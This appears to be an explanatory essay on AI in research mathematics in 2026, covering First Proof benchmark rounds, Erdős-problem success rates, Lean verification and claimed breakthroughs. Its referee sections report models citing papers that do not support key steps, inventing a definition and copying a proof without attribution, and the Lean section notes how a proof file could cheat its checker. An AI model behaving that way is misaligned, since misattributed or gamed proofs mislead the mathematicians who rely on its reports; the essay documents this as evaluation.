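The organisers enforced no rules, but their website defined a solution as one the AI produced autonomously, without people supplying mathematical ideas or isolating the heart of the problem. The blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls OpenAI's suggested retries "strictly against the rules of the project". This objection is fair if OpenAI suggested which ideas to pursue, since choosing which approach to keep working on is a large part of research, but it is much weaker if OpenAI only asked the model to try again. OpenAI later added examples meant to simulate its interactions, rather than the complete transcript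 that the organisers had hoped participants would share.

Expert feedback can help a model even when it contains no new mathematics, because a request to clarify a step points the model to a weakness that the expert found. Choosing among attempts also helps, and Google DeepMind's team called it "a potentially huge performance advantage". A mathematician using the model without an expert's help would have to pick the one good proof out of five themselves.

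### Google DeepMind's entry

Aletheia is a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which one component writes proofs and another checks them. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team pasted in the questions unchanged and passed the answers through a fixed checking prompt. Nobody intervened while Aletheia worked. The team emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline and published them on 18 February, the day before Altman's keynote.

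The team ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. Both answered problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and returned nothing for the other four. The first version was right on problems 2, 5, 9 and 10 but wrong on 7 and 8. The second was right on problems 2, 7, 9 and 10 and arguably on 8, but misread a term in problem 5. The headline figure of six comes from taking the better answer to each problem, while either version alone would have scored four or five. The team admitted using its own expertise to choose between the answers.

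On problem 7, the first version assumed that when one space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic (a number that describes a space's overall shape) is twice as large. This is true of finite spaces but can fail for infinite ones. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, had noticed public models making the same mistake. The second version avoided it, using more than ten times as much computation as anything the team had previously observed. Its answer is probably Aletheia's most impressive, because Weinberger had listed the question as an open problem in a 2023 book before solving it with colleagues.

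At least two academic mathematicians, some with part-time Google ties, judged each answer. They disagreed only on problem 8, which asks whether one can smooth a certain kind of faceted surface while preserving a geometric property. Smoothing each corner separately is fairly easy, but making the smoothed corners fit together along the edges is hard, and the public models the organisers tested had failed at that step. Five of seven experts accepted Aletheia's argument and two wanted more detail, although none of them found an error. Feng and colleagues counted a proof as correct if it would be publishable after minor revisions, and the experts interpreted that standard differently.

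Aletheia therefore had five unanimously accepted solutions and one disputed one, with much less human help than OpenAI's process involved. It also gave no answer to the four problems it could not solve, whereas OpenAI published ten attempts and left mathematicians to work out which were correct. Between them, the companies had credible proofs for eight problems, all except 1 and 3, though neither had all eight on its own.

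### The controlled round of June 2026

For the second round, First Proof ran the tests itself. It accepted only public models, or harnesses that called public models, and gave each system 24 hours with no human input. The four entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and harnesses from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus (ProofCouncil), from UCLA, and from Princeton (Momus). ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness relied mainly on the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

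The ten problems were new and had human proofs of up to eight pages. The organisers first gave them to several weaker models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the final ten. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard to grade the answers. Each answer had a random animal name in place of its system's name, and at least two specialists read it.

The editors gave each answer one of four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" meant that only matters of style remained. "Minor revisions" meant that the referee trusted any knowledgeable mathematician to fix the errors and did not need to see the correction. Both counted as passes. "Major revisions" meant that a flaw would take significant work to repair, and "reject" meant that the approach was not clearly salvageable. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly written or referenced.

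| Problem | Field | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Stochastic differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
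| 6 | Lattice theory | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Model costs** | | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

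ProofCouncil did not solve problem 6 because OpenAI's service failed repeatedly. The organisers thought it could plausibly have solved the problem otherwise, since the underlying model did so on its own. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gave the best score as "six or seven". The team's own paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports that on the other nine problems ProofCouncil solved six and the model alone solved four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 a problem, and the model alone cost about $12. Princeton's score is hard to interpret because timeouts corrupted at least four of its calls.

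Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people from the UCLA team, warns against reading this as a 70% score for AI, since no single system solved all seven.

### What the referees found

Problem 3, about weighted coins, shows how the models failed. Several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

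Some values of p are easy to rule out. Suppose p is 0.4 and there are three coins, each of weight one third. A single head weighs too little, so at least two must come up, which happens with probability 3(0.4)²(0.6) + (0.4)³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 is ruled out. The hard part is to show that the inequality holds for every choice of weights when p is small.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both in effect assumed the difficult part of the problem, a lemma that reduced unequal weights to equal ones, and cited papers that did not contain it. Referees constructed a counterexample to UCLA's version. They also noted that even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's lemma would imply a version of an open conjecture, which is probably at least as hard as the main conjecture related to the problem.

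ProofCouncil ruled out most larger values and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for 2/k seemed to be new. ProofCouncil missed a connection to a 1980s conjecture that had let the human authors prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. It still passed because its mathematics was correct and original.

Referees repeatedly found that the systems proved routine steps in excessive detail but glossed over the crucial one, sometimes citing a reference that did not support it. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to a real paper, and deduced the answer in a few lines. On problem 10, Princeton's system invented a definition of the central concept.

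The successful answers had serious faults too. Richard Schwartz had earlier determined how short a paper Möbius band can be, a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For Problem 2, he changed the question so that no system could simply quote his published theorem. Three systems passed by adapting his proof. Two of them did not cite his paper, and ProofCouncil copied some of it line by line, including the labels. Referees said that a human who submitted such work would probably face immediate rejection, but the grading rules put correctness first.

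Problem 5 is stronger evidence of originality. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to prove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil used a different argument and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of his time, but no system made substantial progress on the full result.

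### The October round

A third round followed in October 2026, with problems whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a wrong answer but scored zero for no answer. A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the counts, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) names the models used in each entry.

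| System | Models used | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Entered by itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's answers cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil's $1,888, both less than their counterparts in June. It also said that each had solved two more problems than in June. That is right for OpenAI's model, which went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from an official score of six to nine, a gain of three unless its June score includes the problem lost to the service failure.

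A harness does not always help. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved fewer problems than the model did alone. In June, UCLA's harness had only matched ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at about forty times the cost. Siege answered just five problems, and only three of its answers were right, despite the penalty for wrong ones.

Humanize was the first entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. All its answers contained major errors, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the public model from the February test. Good writing was still uncommon. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition.

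The rise in scores between June and October is probably real, since the same team and the same company's model both improved on problems with longer human proofs. But *From Solvers to Research* rightly advises against pooling the rounds, because the problems and the marking both changed. With only ten problems, two extra successes could partly reflect an easier set. The organisers plan another round for January 2027.

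### What each kind of round can show

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four weaknesses that the mathematician Terence Tao identified in most evidence about AI and research mathematics: companies announce successes but not failures, they seldom disclose costs, outsiders cannot tell how much humans helped the AI, and part of the answer may already be in the literature. They add a fifth, that different models rarely attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

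The February round did not fully solve any of these, though it improved on an ordinary announcement. Everyone knew there were ten problems, so OpenAI could not report five good attempts and hide five doubtful ones. A company that did badly could still have said nothing. The later rounds fixed the list of entrants in advance, published every answer and its cost, and allowed no human help. They reduced the problem of earlier literature but could not remove it, as the Möbius band question showed.

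Unlike the controlled rounds, the February round could give a glimpse of unreleased systems. First Proof later excluded such systems because it wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. Altman's claim rested on an internal model, so the evidence relevant to it in February was also the least controlled.

The June results make his claim more credible. A public OpenAI model, without help or a second attempt, solved five of ten new research problems for about $12 each, so the company's best system four months earlier could probably do some research-level mathematics. The June results are not evidence for the figure of seven, because the problems and the model were different.

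Outside observers were less impressed by the June results than the scores might suggest. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians, but concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. Scientific American called them useful but "deeply flawed" assistants. Nature's comparison holds if the standard is a specialist in each field, because specialists had solved all ten problems. But no single mathematician attempted all ten in a day, and few would probably have solved five across such different fields.

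The organisers' main reservation is that First Proof tests only what they consider the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has chosen the problem and developed the concepts needed to state it. In every round, a mathematician had already found a precise question worth asking and knew that it had a fairly short answer. By June, Abouzaid and colleagues still had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do the earlier work.

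## Open problems solved with AI

An open problem, unlike a First Proof question, has no known answer. Any solution is therefore new mathematics, but some problems are open because generations of experts have failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone has tried.

By February 2026, AI systems had solved several open problems, nearly all of them neglected. In the nine months after Altman's speech, they solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Open problems therefore directly test his assumption that progress would continue at the same pace.

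### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős posed questions throughout his more than 1,500 papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public catalogue of these questions, which at the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. OpenAI staff withdrew their claim that GPT-5 had solved ten problems listed as open, because it had found solutions that were already published.

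*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, gave GPT-5 each Erdős problem labelled open and told it to search for a solution anyway. In the existing literature, it found full solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. The answer to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which relied on earlier work in German that GPT-5 translated and explained. The paper that settled problem 515 used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. An ordinary search engine would probably have missed both. The searches were useful but produced no new theorems.

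### New results with GPT-5

The same November 2025 collection of case studies also contains four new mathematical results, which Bubeck and colleagues call "modest in scope". The amount of human help varied widely.

One was Erdős problem 848, about sets of whole numbers in which ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1 for every pair of members a and b, including a = b. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, which are 4% of all whole numbers, form such a set. For example, 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 and 7 × 32 + 1 = 225 are both multiples of 25. Erdős asked whether, for large enough N, any other such set could contain more of the numbers from 1 to N.

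The case a = b shows that no such set can contain more than about 10.5% of the numbers. GPT-5 suggested assuming that the set contains a number b whose remainder is not 7 or 18, and using the condition on ab + 1 to restrict every other member. That lowered the limit to about 5.5%. GPT-5 made many errors when it tried to go further, so Sawhney finished the proof. He first showed that if b is even, the limit falls to 3.8%, which is already below 4%. Commenters on Bloom's website had supplied the opening observation and the hint the prompt was based on, so GPT-5 contributed one important step in a largely human proof.

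Christian Coester of Oxford studied algorithms that must stay inside a changing region while moving as little as possible, without knowing the next region in advance. Earlier work showed that in d dimensions, the best possible algorithm moves between √d and d times as far as necessary in the worst case. Coester raised the lower limit to about 1.11√d. He devised the main argument in two dimensions. GPT-5 fixed a technical difficulty and suggested extending the result by splitting the space into planes and treating each in turn. It also constructed, from a single prompt, an example on which one natural strategy fails.

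The other two results needed less help. Sébastien Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin gave GPT-5, running in a scaffold, a 2013 conjecture by Bubeck and Nati Linial about trees, which are networks without loops. Any connected five-point piece of a tree is a star, a path or a fork. The conjecture was that 29 times the number of forks never exceeds 42 times the number of paths plus 144 times the number of stars by more than some fixed amount. GPT-5 proved it, with 504 as the fixed amount. The researchers had first asked it to prove a simpler, known inequality, and they rejected a few incorrect proofs along the way.

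The last problem came from a 2012 conference on learning theory. A network grows one point at a time, and each point is secretly either ordinary or w times as attractive. New points tend to attach to points with many attractive neighbours. The question is whether someone who sees only the finished network can work out w. GPT-5 proved that the share of points with just one link settles at

3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1)).

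The share of points with one link rises steadily from 2/3 when w is 1 towards 3/4 as w grows, so counting these points in a very large network is enough to estimate w. For example, if they make up 69.4% of the network, w is about 4. People supplied some routine details of the proof.

These successes are a selection, and the scaffold had previously failed on a few Erdős problems, although Bubeck and colleagues don't say how many. The collection also includes a cautionary case in which GPT-5 gave the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan an elegant proof about a question that had interested them for years. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same argument nearly three years earlier. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote in the collection that no language model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research.

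### Problem 728, step by step

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems with the help of Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Problem 728, from a paper by Erdős and three co-authors, was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians credited AI with solving fully and autonomously, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026).

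The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where a factorial such as 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The original wording allows easy answers with huge values of a and b, so the new theorem keeps both below a fixed fraction of n. It shows that the excess, a + b − n, can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many values of n.

1. Let b = m, a = m + k and n = 2m, which makes the excess exactly k. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. The condition becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). With k = 2 this works for m = 5, because 21 divides 252, but fails for m = 4, because 15 does not divide 70.
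2. Check one prime p at a time. The division works if no prime occurs more often in the first number than in the second. For m = 4 the obstacle is 3, which divides 15 but not 70.
3. To find how often p divides C(2m, m), add m to itself in base p and count the carries. This is a theorem of Ernst Kummer. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries. The number 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 involves two, so 3 divides 252 exactly twice.
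4. Now consider C(m + k, k), which is the product of m + 1, m + 2, …, m + k divided by k!. Dividing by k! cancels most of the factors of p. What remains is at most the highest power of p that divides any single one of those k numbers. It is therefore enough to find an m whose doubling produces at least that many carries.
5. Primes above 2k cause no trouble. If pᴶ divides m + i, then m falls short of a multiple of pᴶ by only i, which is less than p/2. The last J digits of m in base p are then all larger than p/2, and each produces a carry.
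6. For primes up to 2k, take a very large M, set k to a constant times log M, and look for m between M and 2M. A typical m has many large digits, so doubling it produces at least about log M / log log M carries, up to a constant factor. The highest power of p dividing any of the k numbers is usually much smaller, with an exponent no greater than a fixed multiple of log log M.
7. Some values of m fail for some prime. But when M is large enough, the failures for all the primes up to 2k add up to fewer than the M + 1 candidates. At least one m therefore works for every prime, and repeating the argument with larger M gives infinitely many solutions.

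Kevin Barreto, then at Cambridge, operated the two systems. Their final output was a Lean file, which Sothanaphan translated back into ordinary mathematics. Terence Tao said the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

The method was not very new. Erdős had used similar arguments, and Carl Pomerance had proved related results using Kummer's theorem and the apparent randomness of digits. After the AI proof appeared, Pomerance extended his own method to get a similar result. Tao noticed that the AI's argument works for much larger values of k than the theorem covers. Modified versions of the proof settled problems 729 and 401, so all three January successes rely on the same idea.

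### How often the early attempts succeeded

The best evidence on success rates from before the speech comes from Google DeepMind. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, the agent that later attempted First Proof, from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems then marked open in Bloom's catalogue.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
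|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 had no mathematical value because they relied on a misreading or on flawed wording in the problem, which often made it trivial. Eight of the other 13 were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. Three of the five new solutions settled only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five deserved a research paper by itself and that the right expert could easily have found any of them. The most interesting, for problem 1051, led to a paper after people and AI generalised it.

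The team spent longer searching the literature than checking the proofs. Its count of new solutions was once nine but fell as earlier work turned up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a later figure of four. Problem 397 shows how such a count can shrink. Both Aletheia and the combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved it, but it then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

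A database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled in January showed a similarly low success rate of 1% to 2% for AI attempts at Erdős problems, with most successes on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Tao thought at the time that AI might remain unable to solve even moderately difficult ones.

Altman could therefore truthfully say in February that AI had solved open research problems. But the successes were rare, and most of the solved problems were obscure rather than hard.

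### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had solved the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. The model disproved a conjecture that experts had failed to settle for decades.

A square grid with the right spacing has many pairs of points at distance 1. On a grid of whole-number coordinates, the point (0, 0) is exactly 5 away from (5, 0), (3, 4), (4, 3) and nine other points. If the grid shrinks by a factor of five, every point far enough from the edge has twelve neighbours at distance 1. In larger grids, some distances occur in more directions, but the number of neighbours per point grows very slowly. Erdős's best grids had about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and the term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

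He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many values of n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

The construction generalises the grid. If the point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, the grid's twelve steps come from whole-number solutions to a² + b² = 25. For instance, 3² + 4² = 25, so (3 + 4i)/5 has size 1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, whose equivalents of whole numbers form a lattice, or regular grid, in many dimensions. These systems can have many more steps of size 1. Projecting a suitable part of the lattice onto the plane gives a set of points with many neighbours at distance 1.

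The proof uses an infinite tower of number systems with more and more dimensions, because a single system would not be enough. In simplified terms, suppose that d dimensions give about Aᵈ points, each with about Bᵈ neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. The number of neighbours is then the number of points raised to the fixed power log B / log A, and the conjecture rules out any such fixed power. The hard part is to keep A from growing with d. In an unramified tower, the lattices do not become sparser per dimension as the number of dimensions grows, and Golod and Shafarevich showed that some of these towers never end.

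The improvement is numerically small. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that the mathematician Will Sawin soon obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114. With that exponent, a million times as many points gives each point only about 22% more neighbours on average. The best known upper limit, n^(4/3), would allow a hundred times as many neighbours for the same increase in points, so the exact answer is still open.

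An OpenAI researcher ran the model and two colleagues checked its proof, which the company published without human co-authors. Nine mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom and Gowers, then verified the argument and explained it more simply in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). OpenAI had solicited their paper, but several of the nine are leading mathematicians who would risk their reputations by endorsing a flawed proof.

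Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that other experts were more reserved about the mathematics. Several thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer, because it would probably have needed new ideas. The disproof used existing tools, and its novelty was in applying them to this problem. Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

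Other systems could do much the same. Liu notes that within days Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof, which its model Claude Mythos had found independently. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central design. The Gemini result is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew that AI could solve the problem.

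### Ten proofs in August

Major results came often from July onwards. The table lists five that Liu describes, apart from OpenAI's two large releases and the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date in 2026 | Result | People's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, by a formula that is locally reversible everywhere but sends different points to the same place | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5 | The proof checker Isabelle, within a day |
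| August | Hadamard matrices (grids of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows) for all twelve missing sizes below 2000 | Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude | Direct calculation can confirm each matrix |
| August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering Heinz Hopf's question of 1947 | Alpöge directed an internal version of Claude | Lean, by Boris Alexeev |
| September | Breakdown of the equations of fluid flow, with an added outside force | OpenAI ran a large swarm of agents | About 230,000 lines of Lean |
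| November | The same breakdown without the outside force, which is the Millennium Prize version | Tristan Buckmaster of NYU and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI | About 600,000 lines of Lean |

On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions by its then unreleased model Astra to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. All ten had Lean proofs. One solution showed that a "non-sofic" group exists. A group is the set of symmetries of some object, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in the 1990s, but nobody had found a group without this property. Another solution disproved Alain Connes's conjecture that one can recover certain infinite groups from an algebra built out of them.

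How much people contributed is disputed. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. If so, the model deserves less credit for originality, but the theorems are still true.

The release also illustrates Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. Readers can't judge the model's reliability from ten published proofs without knowing whether OpenAI tried twenty problems or several thousand.

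### The 722 manuscripts and their denominator

In October, OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts. It released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which Liu groups into 372 families of results, and said that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The success rate was therefore

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%,

or roughly one problem in eleven. This includes problems on which the model made progress without a full solution.

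Many mathematicians had posed these problems, and some of the answers are major results. The model proved that in four-dimensional space, a Kakeya set, which contains a line segment of length 1 pointing in every direction, must itself be fully four-dimensional. It also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. People seem to have given little help with each problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model mostly received a single prompt for each, and OpenAI credited the manuscripts to the company alone.

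About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they came out. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's colleagues later ran a checking agent on eleven of the preprints and found mistakes in every one, though a mistake in a preprint does not always invalidate its theorem. If only the verified half counted, and the families divided in the same proportion as the manuscripts, the rate would be nearer 5%, or about 190 results.

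Other tests that disclose their failures give a range of rates.

| System | Problems attempted | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | 5, full or partial | 0.7% | Feng and colleagues |
| Formal proof agent from Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and variants | 9 | 2.5% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 | 2 | 3% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
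| OpenAI internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, full or partial | 9% | Liu |

The rise in the rate from 0.7% to 9% between December and October doesn't mean that AI became thirteen times better, because the problems differed and a rate depends on their difficulty as much as on the system. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent also resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from a catalogue of number sequences. That is also about 9%, but these conjectures were much more obscure. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of the 492 conjectures from that work, most had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

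Bloom, by contrast, chose the 68 problems for his test with Adamczewski because they looked like the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems left. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Two is still impressive, since a human solution to any of the problems would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The results may also understate the models' ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it in Lean.

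Lists of open problems also get harder over time, because solved problems are removed. By the time Bloom made his selection, AI had already solved several of the best-known Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem. AI could therefore improve considerably while its success rate on the remaining problems stays at 3%.

Bloom had criticised the use of his catalogue as a benchmark because mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems that AI had solved. But he and Adamczewski call the solutions to three famous problems, numbers 90 (unit distances), 146 and 183, "a watershed moment" for AI in research.

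### 3SUM and shortest paths

Another result from October overturned two assumptions in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a straightforward method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of places on a map of n places, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had reduced these times by small factors but had never lowered the exponent.

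Researchers came to assume that 3SUM and shortest paths have no fast algorithms. In the 1990s, Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars used the assumption about 3SUM to argue that many geometry problems have no fast algorithms either. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams later used the assumption about shortest paths to argue the same for a group of network problems. In each case, the argument is that a fast algorithm for the geometry or network problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3SUM or shortest paths, respectively.

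Both assumptions are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Vassilevska Williams had built much of her own work on one of the assumptions, so few people could have been better placed to find a mistake as she checked the proof.

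The new 3SUM algorithm has little practical use. For a million numbers, its lower exponent would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. Its importance is theoretical, because arguments that relied on these assumptions no longer support the conclusions researchers drew from them.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Selective reporting distorts estimates of how often AI succeeds, but a correct proof is still correct even if the system failed at 3,999 other problems. Lean lets outsiders confirm a result without trusting the company or knowing how many attempts failed.

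A Lean check can also catch errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised. After the Lean proof was complete, the human authors noticed that one of the constructions in ChatGPT's draft did not work. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and discovered that Aristotle had found the gap and replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

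The check has to guard against cheating as well as mistakes. A file could redefine a term to make the theorem trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which requires the submitted statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy exactly. It permits only Lean's three standard assumptions, then uses the kernel, the small program at Lean's core, to check every step. A user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

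Matching the Lean statement to the intended theorem is easy for a short classical conjecture, but OpenAI's September proof about fluid flow led to a dispute over whether its formal statement matched the informal one. Many of Aletheia's 50 worthless answers would have passed a Lean check against the flawed question. A Lean check also doesn't establish whether a result is new, interesting or based on someone else's idea.

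In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that earlier researchers had all begun with the same standard moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas. Its raw proof was poor, however, and an expert had to work out what it meant before others could use it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had posed it in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof.

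The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that the other points all have a real part of 1/2, which means they lie on one vertical line.

The positions of the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million; there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error at x is never more than √x log x / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. At one million this limit is about 550, compared with an actual error of 130. The theorem now guarantees such a limit however large x is, which could not be established by counting primes.

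According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several different Lean proof checkers had confirmed every step. Both the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the proof. The release also proves the result for a wider family of functions.

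People can't yet read the proof in any useful sense. Alpöge's attempt at a conventional version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians often value a proof mainly for methods they can use elsewhere, and extracting any from this one may take them a long time.

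The proof was a collaboration between Claude and Alpöge, a specialist who had been interested in the problem since he was a student. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than the unit distance disproof of what a model can do alone, but much stronger evidence of how much AI can help an expert. By comparison, the best autonomous solutions to Erdős problems in February were ones the right specialist could have found with little effort.

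## The gluon formula of February 2026

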